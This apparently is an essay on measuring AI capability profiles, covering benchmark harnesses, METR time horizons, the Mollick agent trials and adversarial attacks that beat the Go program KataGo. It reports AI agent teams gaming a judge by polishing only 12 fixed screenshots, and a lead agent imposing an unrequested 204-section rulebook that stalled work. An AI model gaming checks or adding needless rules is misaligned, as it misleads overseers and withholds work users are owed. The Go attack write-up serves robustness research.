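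The assumption matters most for the highest scores, where claims of superhuman ability are made. If a system scores +6 and the best of a thousand people scored +3.2, the tester knows that the system beat all thousand. The previous section's estimate that one adult in a billion would score above +6 came entirely from the normal curve, and a bell-shaped curve with thicker tails (Student's *t* with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation) gives about one in 3,500. Above the best person tested, a z-score still measures distance from the average, but it is poor evidence of how many people could do as well.

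### Inferring abilities from what tasks demand

Calling a z-score on AIME a z-score in "mathematics" assumes that the contest measures mathematical ability and little else. Zhou and colleagues tried to remove this assumption in a 2026 *Nature* paper that introduced ADeLe, short for "AI evaluation with Demand Levels". ADeLe defines 18 abilities in advance, including attention, reasoning, and knowledge of various sciences. Experts wrote a rubric for each ability to rate how much of it a test question requires. The testers then look at how a model's success rate falls as the required level rises. This gives a profile of the difficulty a model can handle in each ability, instead of an average over whatever questions a benchmark happens to include.

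Benchmark labels turned out to be unreliable. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with those they actually measured. The overlap was 40% at best, and it was zero for nine of them, including one called "Reasoning". A profile based on these labels could show a weakness in reasoning when the questions were hard for some other reason.

The profiles also predict failures on new kinds of task. The team profiled 15 models and predicted which questions each would get right on unseen tasks. For pairs of questions where a model got one right and one wrong, the team's predictions gave the correctly answered question the higher chance of success 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. These models were much weaker than today's, with OpenAI's o1 among the best, and the team is calling for an updated version.

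An August 2026 study, *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, applies the same idea to six systems from Google and OpenAI. To produce the ranking of eight mental abilities given in the first section, the researchers collected about 19,500 questions from 22 benchmarks and had two language models rate each question's demand for each of 18 abilities from 0 to 5. They dropped two abilities on which the ratings disagreed too much and merged the remaining 16 into eight, because questions that required one ability often required certain others. They then used a statistical model to estimate each system's level in each ability from the questions it got right and wrong. Roughly, a system should succeed on a question when its abilities exceed the question's demands, and the ability in which it falls furthest short counts most.

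Scores varied more between abilities than between systems. Each system's average score across the eight abilities fell between about 2.6 and 3.7 on the study's logarithmic scale. The average score for each ability across the six systems ranged from 0.29 for object permanence to 5.59 for semantic memory. If this is right, choosing a suitable task helps more than choosing another system.

These gaps are less certain than they look. The systems answered 59.0% of the questions that needed semantic memory and 56.8% of those that needed instrumental reasoning, yet the estimates for the two abilities were 5.59 and 1.22. The success rates are so close because most questions needed both abilities. The statistical model had to attribute each failure to one ability or another, so the estimates depend on its assumptions. When the researchers simulated 20 systems with known abilities, the method recovered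 their profiles well, but the simulation used the same assumptions.

The other problem is that the levels are not equivalent across abilities. A demand of 4 on memory and a demand of 4 on social understanding are each high for that ability, but they may not be equally hard. If the scale for language were lenient and the scale for planning strict, all six systems would look better at language than at planning. That could explain some of the similarity between their profiles, and it weakens the previous section's point that different AI systems have the same weaknesses and so can't cover for one another. Results from people on the same questions would help settle this. If people's profiles had the same shape, the systems would not be jagged in Morris and colleagues' sense.

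Comparisons between systems on a single ability are safer, because any leniency in the scale affects both systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored an estimated 4.25 for planning, and the next-best system 2.37, a gap of nearly two levels of demand. However, the researchers say their levels don't correspond to fixed shares of the human population, so the profile can show that one system plans better than another, but not whether either plans better than people.

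### One model, two scores

Even with the tasks and the human reference fixed, the tester must decide which harness, the software around the model, to include in the system being tested. ARC-AGI-3, a newer test from ARC Prize, consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

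The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses each company's own tools for managing memory. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so they don't overflow.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
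|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the harness changed the score by 36 to 81 percentage points.

OpenAI had complained about the test before Astra's release. Its paper *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra confirm the effect.

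Astra's result needed both the harness and a better model. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same memory features and scored only 38.3%, although on a different set of games. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, therefore overstates the harness's role.

A more elaborate harness can contribute more to a model's score, however. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan their moves. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public games this way, without any change to the model. They reported this score themselves, and they reran low-scoring games at a higher effort setting and kept the better result.

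The harness can change which model scores higher. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that on the standard harness Claude Fable 5.2 scores 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%. ARC Prize's results page instead lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The same page shows GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in a single column, although the first score comes from the standard harness and the second from the Provider Adapter. On the standard harness, GPT-6 scored 62.7%.

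These percentages compare a system's play with a human baseline, and don't measure the share of people it beats. To set the baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of moves among those who completed each level. A score of 100% means completing every level in no more moves than that. The average person would score lower, because the median leaves out people who gave up on a level. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. Even Astra's lower score may therefore be better than an average person's, but its higher score doesn't show that it beats the best players. The score also stops at 100%, so it doesn't show how far a system surpasses the baseline. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used on average 51.7% fewer moves per level than the baseline.

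ARC Prize reports both figures because they measure different things. The standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. The higher figure is fairer for comparing models with people. The human players remembered what they had been thinking a move earlier, so a harness that discards the model's earlier reasoning gives it a handicap that no person had.

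The same reasoning limits what the harness may add. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and run code, and Astra built its own maze solvers and planners. The human testers had no such tools, and ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Zeng and colleagues' harness also supplies a method for solving the games, so its designers deserve some of the credit. Those scores are legitimate for claims about the model and harness together, but that combination needs its own name, and the fair human comparison is with people who have a computer and know how to program.

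The tester has to use the same harness for the whole profile. Suppose a model scores 90 on coding and 40 on games with one harness, and 50 on coding and 85 on games with another. A table of its best results would show 90 and 85, but neither harness produces both scores. The table would describe a real system only if the model could switch between the harnesses by itself, and the tester would have to run it that way to find out.

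## Finding the easy tasks that a strong system fails

A capability profile can reveal weaknesses only in abilities that testers thought to measure. Test makers mostly write hard tasks, because tasks that every system passes don't help rank the systems. A system can therefore do well on many difficult tests and still fail at a task so ordinary that nobody tested it, so finding these failures takes a deliberate search.

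### Where to look

The easiest place to start is a task that the system already passes. The tester changes one feature at a time, such as the wording, the numbers or the length, or adds an irrelevant detail. Apple researchers, for example, added to a problem about counting kiwis that some of them were smaller than average. People should try the new versions too, because a change that also makes people fail doesn't reveal jaggedness. Each version needs several runs, since a single wrong answer may be chance. If a system solves the original ten times out of ten and the variant only twice, the change almost certainly caused the failures.

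A system's overall score on a long job can hide a weakness in one simple step. Suppose a system completes a 20-step job half the time. It might succeed at each step 96.6% of the time (0.966^20 ≈ 0.5), or it might succeed 99% of the time at 19 of the steps and only 60% of the time at the other (0.99^19 × 0.6 ≈ 0.5). The overall score is about the same in both cases, so the tester has to try the steps separately to tell which is true.

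OSWorld, which tests how well a model operates a desktop computer, is a good example. Its makers traced 75% of failed examples to inaccurate mouse clicks, according to *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* by METR, a research organization that measures how much AI systems can do on their own. Most people would not think of clicking as a skill. But METR doubts that inaccurate clicks fully explain the failures, because models also did poorly on WebArena, where they can work from a web page's underlying structure instead of a picture of the screen.

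Both of these searches depend on the tester's imagination. A tester can rely on it less by drawing real jobs at random from what people ask the system to do and having experienced workers judge the results. A random sample also shows how common a failure is. METR expects benchmarks to be easier for AI than real tasks in the same field, because benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy for developers to train models on them. It adds that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, whose main skills hardly appear in the benchmarks it studied.

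A random sample of requests has to be large to reliably include rare failures. If a weak point affects 1% of requests, a sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including an affected one (1 − 0.99^50), and a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance.

### The consultants experiment

In the 2023 experiment that introduced the word "jagged", Dell'Acqua and colleagues built a task to defeat GPT-4, then the most capable model available. They randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training in how to write prompts.

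About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe through 18 tasks, such as proposing designs, dividing up the market and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this kind of work well. The other half advised a fictional company on which of its brands had the most growth potential, using a spreadsheet and interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. GPT-4 tended to reach the wrong conclusion when given the instructions and the files.

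| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: quality, out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe project: tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe project: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Brand case: correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

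On the shoe project, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced 32% higher-quality work on average. On the brand case, they were right 19 percentage points less often than consultants without AI. They also finished sooner, and graders who did not know the right answer found their arguments more coherent, even when the recommendation was wrong. Training in prompting did not help on this case and may have hurt, although the difference between the AI groups with and without training was significant only at the 10% level.

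Dell'Acqua and colleagues call their reliance on a single task that the AI fails "an inherent limitation". They tested and revised the tasks several times until each fell on the intended side of the frontier of AI capability. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary consulting work can contain a task that only looks suitable for AI, but it doesn't measure how often consultants would meet one.

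The study also measured people using GPT-4, not GPT-4 alone, so it doesn't show how often the model itself was right. Across both AI groups, about 65% of consultants got the brand case right. If those who ignored GPT-4's answer did as well as the unaided group, that result is consistent with GPT-4 always being wrong and about 23% of the AI users following it, or with GPT-4 being right half the time and about 56% following it.

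GPT-4 is long obsolete, and the researchers expected the frontier to move with each new model. The finding that has aged best is that many of these consultants could not tell that they had reached a task where the AI would mislead them, even though they were experts in the field and their performance affected their bonuses.

### Why good average quality doesn't reveal the failures

Gans offers a mathematical model of this problem. Tasks lie along a line, and the AI has exact answers at randomly scattered points on it. For any task in between, it estimates the answer from the nearest known point on each side. If those points are at *a* and *b*, the expected squared error for a task at *x* is

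error = (*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. In a gap of length 4, the error is 0.75 at one unit from an edge and 1 in the middle. The average error over a gap of length *X* is *X*/6.

With *λ* known points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/*λ* long. But a task at a random place on the line is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one, because long gaps cover more of the line. The gap around such a task averages 2/*λ*. The user's expected error is therefore 1/(3*λ*), twice the figure calculated from the average gap.

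Gans then compares two users of the same AI. An answer is worth 1 − error/*q*, where *q* is the user's tolerance for error, and not using the AI is worth zero. A "blind" user knows only the average quality and has to accept every answer or none. A "calibrated" user also knows how large an error to expect on each task.

If *λ* = 1 and *q* = 0.25, the expected error is 1/3, so the blind user would average 1 − (1/3)/0.25 = −0.33 per task and is better off without the AI. By Gans's formulas, the calibrated user would rely on the AI for about half of the tasks and gain about 0.26 per task, averaged over all tasks. Both users have the same AI, so the difference comes entirely from knowing where it fails.

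The consultants resembled blind users, since a coherent argument was no sign of a correct one. Searching for weak points makes a user better calibrated, and the AI can help by marking what it is unsure of. In *The Overhang*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5.1 to reconstruct the novelist Umberto Eco's library from videos, photographs and catalogs. The model placed about 5,000 books among 27,000 shelf slots and labeled each one "certain", "guess" or "unknown". These labels are useful only if they are accurate, so a tester should check how many of the "certain" books are right.

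Gans chose these assumptions to keep the mathematics manageable, and they aren't evidence that real failures are scattered this way. In the model, known points are equally dense everywhere. Gans acknowledges that real coverage varies, which would leave some regions persistently hard. In that case, a tester could find weak points by comparing the system's results on different kinds of work.

### Time horizons across kinds of work

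METR makes such comparisons using time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human professional takes, that the model completes half the time. It is a measure of difficulty, not of how long the model can keep working. In METR's formula, the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person and *h* is the model's horizon. On METR's software tasks *k* is roughly 0.87, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon would complete about 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour ones.

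In July 2025, METR estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks. Horizons for software, mathematics contests and science questions ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. If a model could handle programming tasks that take a person 100 minutes, a horizon 50 times shorter would limit it to computer-use tasks of about two minutes. A 50-fold increase takes between five and six doublings, or nearly two years at four months each, which agrees with METR's estimate of the lag.

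The size of the gap is uncertain. OSWorld's public results gave only overall scores, so METR had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and it warns that the result for any one benchmark is noisy. Time horizons also don't suit every ability. For example, the length of a video hardly affected how often models answered questions about it correctly.

METR takes a similar position in 2026. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results, describes AI capabilities as uneven relative to people and predicts that horizons across all economically valuable work will differ by several orders of magnitude. The page still cites the earlier comparison for evidence from other fields. Since May 2026, it has also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because METR has too few tasks that long. The best models now exceed the range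 that the test can reliably measure in software, their strongest field.

METR's results for an older model, GPT-5, are more useful for finding weak points. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A tester could look for what the tasks it always failed have in common.

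### The scores of GPT-6 Astra

Computer use has improved since METR's comparison. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the benchmark, at about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

In other results collected by the AGI Society, Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating work. It also scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. Judging by these percentages, Astra seems brilliant at mathematics, fairly good with computers and poor at automation.

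Like Gemini's raw scores, these scores don't support any such conclusion without human results, and the AGI Society gives none for FrontierMath, OSWorld 2.0 or AutomationBench. The table below shows how two sets of invented human scores would change how to interpret the AI scores.

| | Astra | People, case 1 | Astra's lead | People, case 2 | Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 10% | +87.6 | 10% | +87.6 |
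| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | 90% | −17.4 | 60% | +12.6 |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | 30% | +11.4 | 95% | −53.6 |

In the first case, Astra is weakest at computer use, but even its lowest score is better than people's. In the second, automation is a severe weakness. Astra's scores alone aren't enough to tell which case is true.

People completed 72.36% of the tasks in the original OSWorld. Astra scored 72.6% on a different version of the test, so the two figures don't show that the model has just caught up with people. ARC-AGI-3 has a proper human baseline, and Astra needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, although its score there depended heavily on the harness.

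A tester who can't afford a full human baseline could give people only the tasks that Astra failed. If most people solve them easily, the tester has found a weak point. This method can't show whether Astra or people are better overall, because it leaves out the tasks where Astra succeeded and people might have failed.

A general score is even less help in finding weaknesses, because two models with the same score can have different weak points. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol 61 on the Intelligence Index, but Astra scored seven points higher than Sol on OSWorld 2.0.

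### From wrong answers to poor judgment

The best-known simple failures have disappeared one by one. Chatbots that could solve Olympiad problems used to miscount the Rs in "strawberry". By the time of an interview with Mollick published by Sana Labs, OpenAI could report that ChatGPT counted three. A correct answer to such a famous question is weak evidence that the underlying problem is fixed, because the question and its answer may have appeared many times in the training data. A tester would also try other words, and misspellings such as "strawbrerry", which has four Rs.

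The failures in newer models are harder to describe. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, can do some very difficult work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that it solved two open problems in black hole physics and, in 30 hours, translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Mollick tried it on work further from its makers' main interests, and it turned a small USB keyboard into a game console with six games. Mollick could find no public instructions for this, yet everything worked the first time.

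When asked to start a business, the model compared 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the service's first issues, and planned the marketing and prices. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed by the same plan from a team of MBA students. The model estimated that the business had a 20% to 40% chance of success. Mollick ended the trial before finding out whether the model could run the business, so the trial is evidence only about its planning.

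The model's weaknesses were in taste, judgment and finding its own faults. When Mollick complained that the first version of the Auden course was dull, the model produced a children's game about ringing bells. It also explained the poems' rhythm and word choice confidently without taking into account what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it hadn't found any of them on its own.

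A larger project went wrong in a similar way. Teams of Fable 5.2 agents built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days, according to 新智元's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trials. The quality varied, and three teams separately made a cyclone of circling animals. Mollick told the agents to stop building new worlds and polish the existing ones. A few days later, daily output had fallen from hundreds of worlds to about a dozen.

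To measure "polish", the agents required each new version of a world to beat the old one on 12 fixed screenshots in a blind vote by a panel of AI judges. Teams soon learned to improve just those 12 views. The lead agent banned this and wrote stricter rules, and by the next morning there was an 84-section rulebook that Mollick had never requested. The agents added a rule for every new problem and never removed one. Within 12 days the rulebook had 204 sections and 87,500 words, and approving a single world took about a day.

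Similarly, a research paper that Mollick commissioned grew to 182 pages because the model answered each criticism by adding another analysis. 新智元 reports that nearly every project had AI critics or judges, but none of them checked whether the work had become too long or repetitive. The agents could find some faults, such as when the lead agent caught the teams gaming the screenshots, but they did not assess whether all the checking still served the original purpose. Mollick eventually had Fable 5.2 form a separate team of consultants, whose changes brought output back to more than 30 worlds a day while keeping most of the quality checks.

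These trials are one person's experience with projects they chose, and the instructions may have caused some of the problems. Mollick concedes that "polish" was vague, and he often could not tell whether a problem came from the team or from how it was managed. Human organizations also build bureaucracies that nobody wanted. The rulebook counts as a weak point in the sense used here only if a comparable human team would have noticed the problem sooner, and nobody gave a human team the same job.

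Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Fable 5.2 made a large gain on the Remote Labor Index, but Anthropic's smaller Claude Opus 5.5 kept a lead on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, where a judge rates the finished work. Mowshowitz also finds Opus 5.5 better at editing. These are further small signs that judgment improves less reliably than problem-solving, though judges' ratings can also reflect a preference for one model's style. Either way, testers should repeat old tests on a more powerful model rather than assume it has kept every strength of a weaker one.

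Testers can measure how well a system notices faults by planting some in drafts. They could give the system and a group of professional editors the same drafts, containing 20 factual errors and 20 faults of judgment, such as needless repetition or a chapter that is far too long. They would ask both only to prepare the drafts for publication. Suppose the editors fix 15 of each kind, while the system fixes 19 factual errors but only four faults of judgment. The testers would then point out the 16 faults of judgment it missed. If the system fixes nearly all of those, as Fable 5.2 did with the Auden course, it can repair such faults but often fails to notice them.

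## Testing a superhuman player against an opponent: the case of Go

A tester who rewords questions or plants faults in drafts has to guess where a system is weak, while an opponent who wants to win can keep trying until something works. A clear example comes from the board game Go, in which the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in 2016. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that beat a stronger program almost every time and that a person could learn to use.

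In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround the most territory. Connected stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

### How KataGo chooses a move

The program was KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019 and which became the strongest publicly available Go program. Given a position, its neural network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win.

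KataGo then looks ahead with a tree search. Starting from the current position, it follows a promising move, a likely reply and so on until it reaches a position it hasn't examined. The network estimates who is winning there, and the program uses the estimate to update its scores for the moves that led to it. Each of these passes is called a visit. KataGo learned by playing against itself, training its network to predict both the moves that the search selected and the winner.

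KataGo gets stronger with more search visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo's best network in 2022 played about as well as a top-100 European player without any search. At 4,096 visits per move, it was much stronger than the best human.

### Training an attacker

Wang and colleagues froze a copy of KataGo, so that it could not learn from its losses, and trained a second network by having it play against the copy. This attacker started with random weights and learned only from its own moves, because imitating KataGo's moves would have taught it to play good Go, not to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. When the attacker looked ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, but it had no access to that network's weights. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones once it won often enough.

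The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo passed while it was behind under the rules used for computer play. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

They repeated the training against the patched version and got a new attacker with a different method. It also beat the original KataGo, even when KataGo searched far more than it needed to be superhuman:

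| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The attacker used only 600 visits per move. The last row covers just 50 games, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. KataGo still lost most of its games when it searched more than 2,000 times as much, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

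The attacker plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned its method by studying records of its games. Playing without computer help, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would beat practically anyone.

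Go players had practiced against KataGo and analyzed games with it for years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before. Heavy use by experts is therefore weak evidence that a system has no such flaw.

### The ring that KataGo misjudges

The attacker starts by placing a small group of stones inside KataGo's territory. KataGo surrounds the group with a large ring of stones, and the attacker then surrounds the ring and fills its liberties one by one. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but plays elsewhere. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. A human novice can easily learn to defend against this attack.

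Wu explained the error in a reply to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post about the attack. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighboring points, so it had to count the liberties of a long group by passing a running total from stone to stone.

Suppose a line of stones has five liberties. At each stone, the network takes the total from one side, adds any liberties of that stone and passes the result to the next. It does the same in the other direction, so at every stone it can calculate that the group has five. If the two ends of the line join to form a ring, the running total comes back around and the network counts the same liberties again. After two laps it has counted ten, so a group close to capture looks safe.

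A correct method would be harder to learn, and KataGo had few examples to learn it from. Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1% of games contain a large ring that is not already safe. In the positions Wu tried, breaking the ring usually removed the error, even when the stones inside were still surrounded. This is good evidence that the error depends on the ring, but it doesn't prove that double counting is the reason. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general explanation, that the network's design and the lack of examples together caused the error.

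### Why one rating fails

Chess and Go players often use Elo ratings, which turn the difference between two players' ratings, *d*, into a chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A 97% win rate against KataGo should put the attacker about 600 Elo points above it. Suppose an amateur beats the attacker in 90% of games, an invented figure that corresponds to a lead of about 380 points. The amateur should then be about 980 points above KataGo and beat it more than 99% of the time, but an amateur who doesn't know the attacker's trick has almost no chance against KataGo.

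The results are non-transitive, like rock-paper-scissors. KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker. Ratings can't represent this, because they put all players in a single order.

A member of the research team made a similar point in the discussion of the 2023 post. The attacker had trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs. A player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked player would have a rating of about 3,245, enough for the top 250. Yet the researcher, a self-described weak amateur, could beat the attacker.

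Ratings work well enough among players who all try to play good Go. The attacker is a counterexample to earlier research, cited by Wang and colleagues, arguing that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, which would make comparisons at KataGo's level especially reliable. A tester should therefore report results separately for each kind of opponent, including one trained specifically to beat the system.

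### Attempts to repair the weakness

Wu began to fix KataGo in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker then won none of its 50 games against a version from May 2023, even though KataGo used only 32 visits of search per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same version with KataGo using 4,096 visits.

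Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defenses. One was an arms race, with nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. The other replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design that can connect distant parts of the board directly. For each defense, they trained new attackers:

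| Defended system | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
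| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits, so every version in the table played above human level in ordinary games.

In the gift attack, which involves no ring, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. This rule almost never matters, and Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when the rule changed. The mistake takes only two or three moves to play out, so extra search corrects it more easily than it corrects the ring error.

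The transformer result counts against part of Wu's explanation. If the ring error came only from passing totals between neighboring points, a network without that limit should have avoided it. The transformer still lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker, although it was a weaker player and reached top human level only at 32,768 visits. The shortage of examples remains a plausible cause, since the transformer also learned by playing itself and large rings would rarely have appeared in its games.

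The same shortage helps explain why the repairs didn't last. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu points out that rings differ in many ways, such as size, liberties and whether the stones inside are safe. People find these variations about equally easy, but the network doesn't generalize well from one to another. An attacker also tends to settle on the first weakness that wins, so a successful attack doesn't show how many other weaknesses there are.

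The defenses did help. The separately trained attacker almost stopped winning against the nine-round version when that version searched more, and the new attacks on KataGo won less often than the original one when KataGo searched a lot. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power. They suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but in their nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them.

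Later results are encouraging but don't settle whether a Go program can withstand a new attacker. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers and reduced the ring attack's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. They tested the network on 24 games from Wang and colleagues, not against an attacker trained to beat it. The KataGo project has since released transformer networks. According to *Transformers are here*, a post by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, these networks misread complicated fights less often. That is an improvement in ordinary play, but an attacker would look for positions that ordinary play doesn't reach.

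三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in an August 2026 livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones. Ke said that researchers used a very weak program to beat a strong one and that people then copied it. This closely matches the attack from 2022, so his remarks are poor evidence that the trick still works on the newest networks.

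### Whether KataGo is superhuman

The 2023 post argued that there were probably no superhuman Go programs, because a prepared human could reliably beat the best one. It compared the attack to preparation in chess. If a player used a computer to find a surprising answer to one of Magnus Carlsen's favorite openings and won, they would still have beaten him. In this view, only the result counts, regardless of where the winner's knowledge came from.

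A critic in the discussion called the title misleading because people were carrying out a plan that a computer had found, using a substantial share of the compute used to train KataGo. The critic argued that if someone beat Carlsen after practicing millions of times against a perfect simulation of him, it would be doubtful whether the win was real. Defenders of the word "superhuman" can add that KataGo still beats every human who plays ordinary Go.

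A match in July 2026 indicates how large that advantage is. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). In the deciding game, the head start put Shin 18.5 points ahead and gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning. He also had five hours to think, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. Even so, few people in the Go world had expected him to win the match. His win in the second game was the first by any professional in an official game against KataGo, according to 천's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (2026).

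Shin won with ordinary Go, avoiding fights and securing territory. The best player in the world needed two extra stones to compete with KataGo, while Pelrine, an amateur using a trick, could give KataGo nine and still win. The versions and conditions differed, so the two handicaps aren't directly comparable, but they show how much KataGo's strength depends on its opponent's method.

"Superhuman" can mean two things here. A system is superhuman in the typical case if it does better than the best human against the opponents it usually meets. It is superhuman in the worst case if it does better even against whichever opponent is hardest for it. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 opponents play ordinary Go and always lose to KataGo, while one uses the ring attack and loses only 2.7% of the time. Then

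typical-case win rate = 0.999 × 100% + 0.001 × 2.7% ≈ 99.9%

worst-case win rate = 2.7%

The typical case can change even if the system doesn't. If half of the opponents learned the attack, KataGo's average win rate would fall to about 51%. I think this answers most of the critic's objection about computing power. Finding the weakness took a lot of computation, but anyone who reads about it can then use it. The objection would be stronger if each new opponent had to repeat the search.

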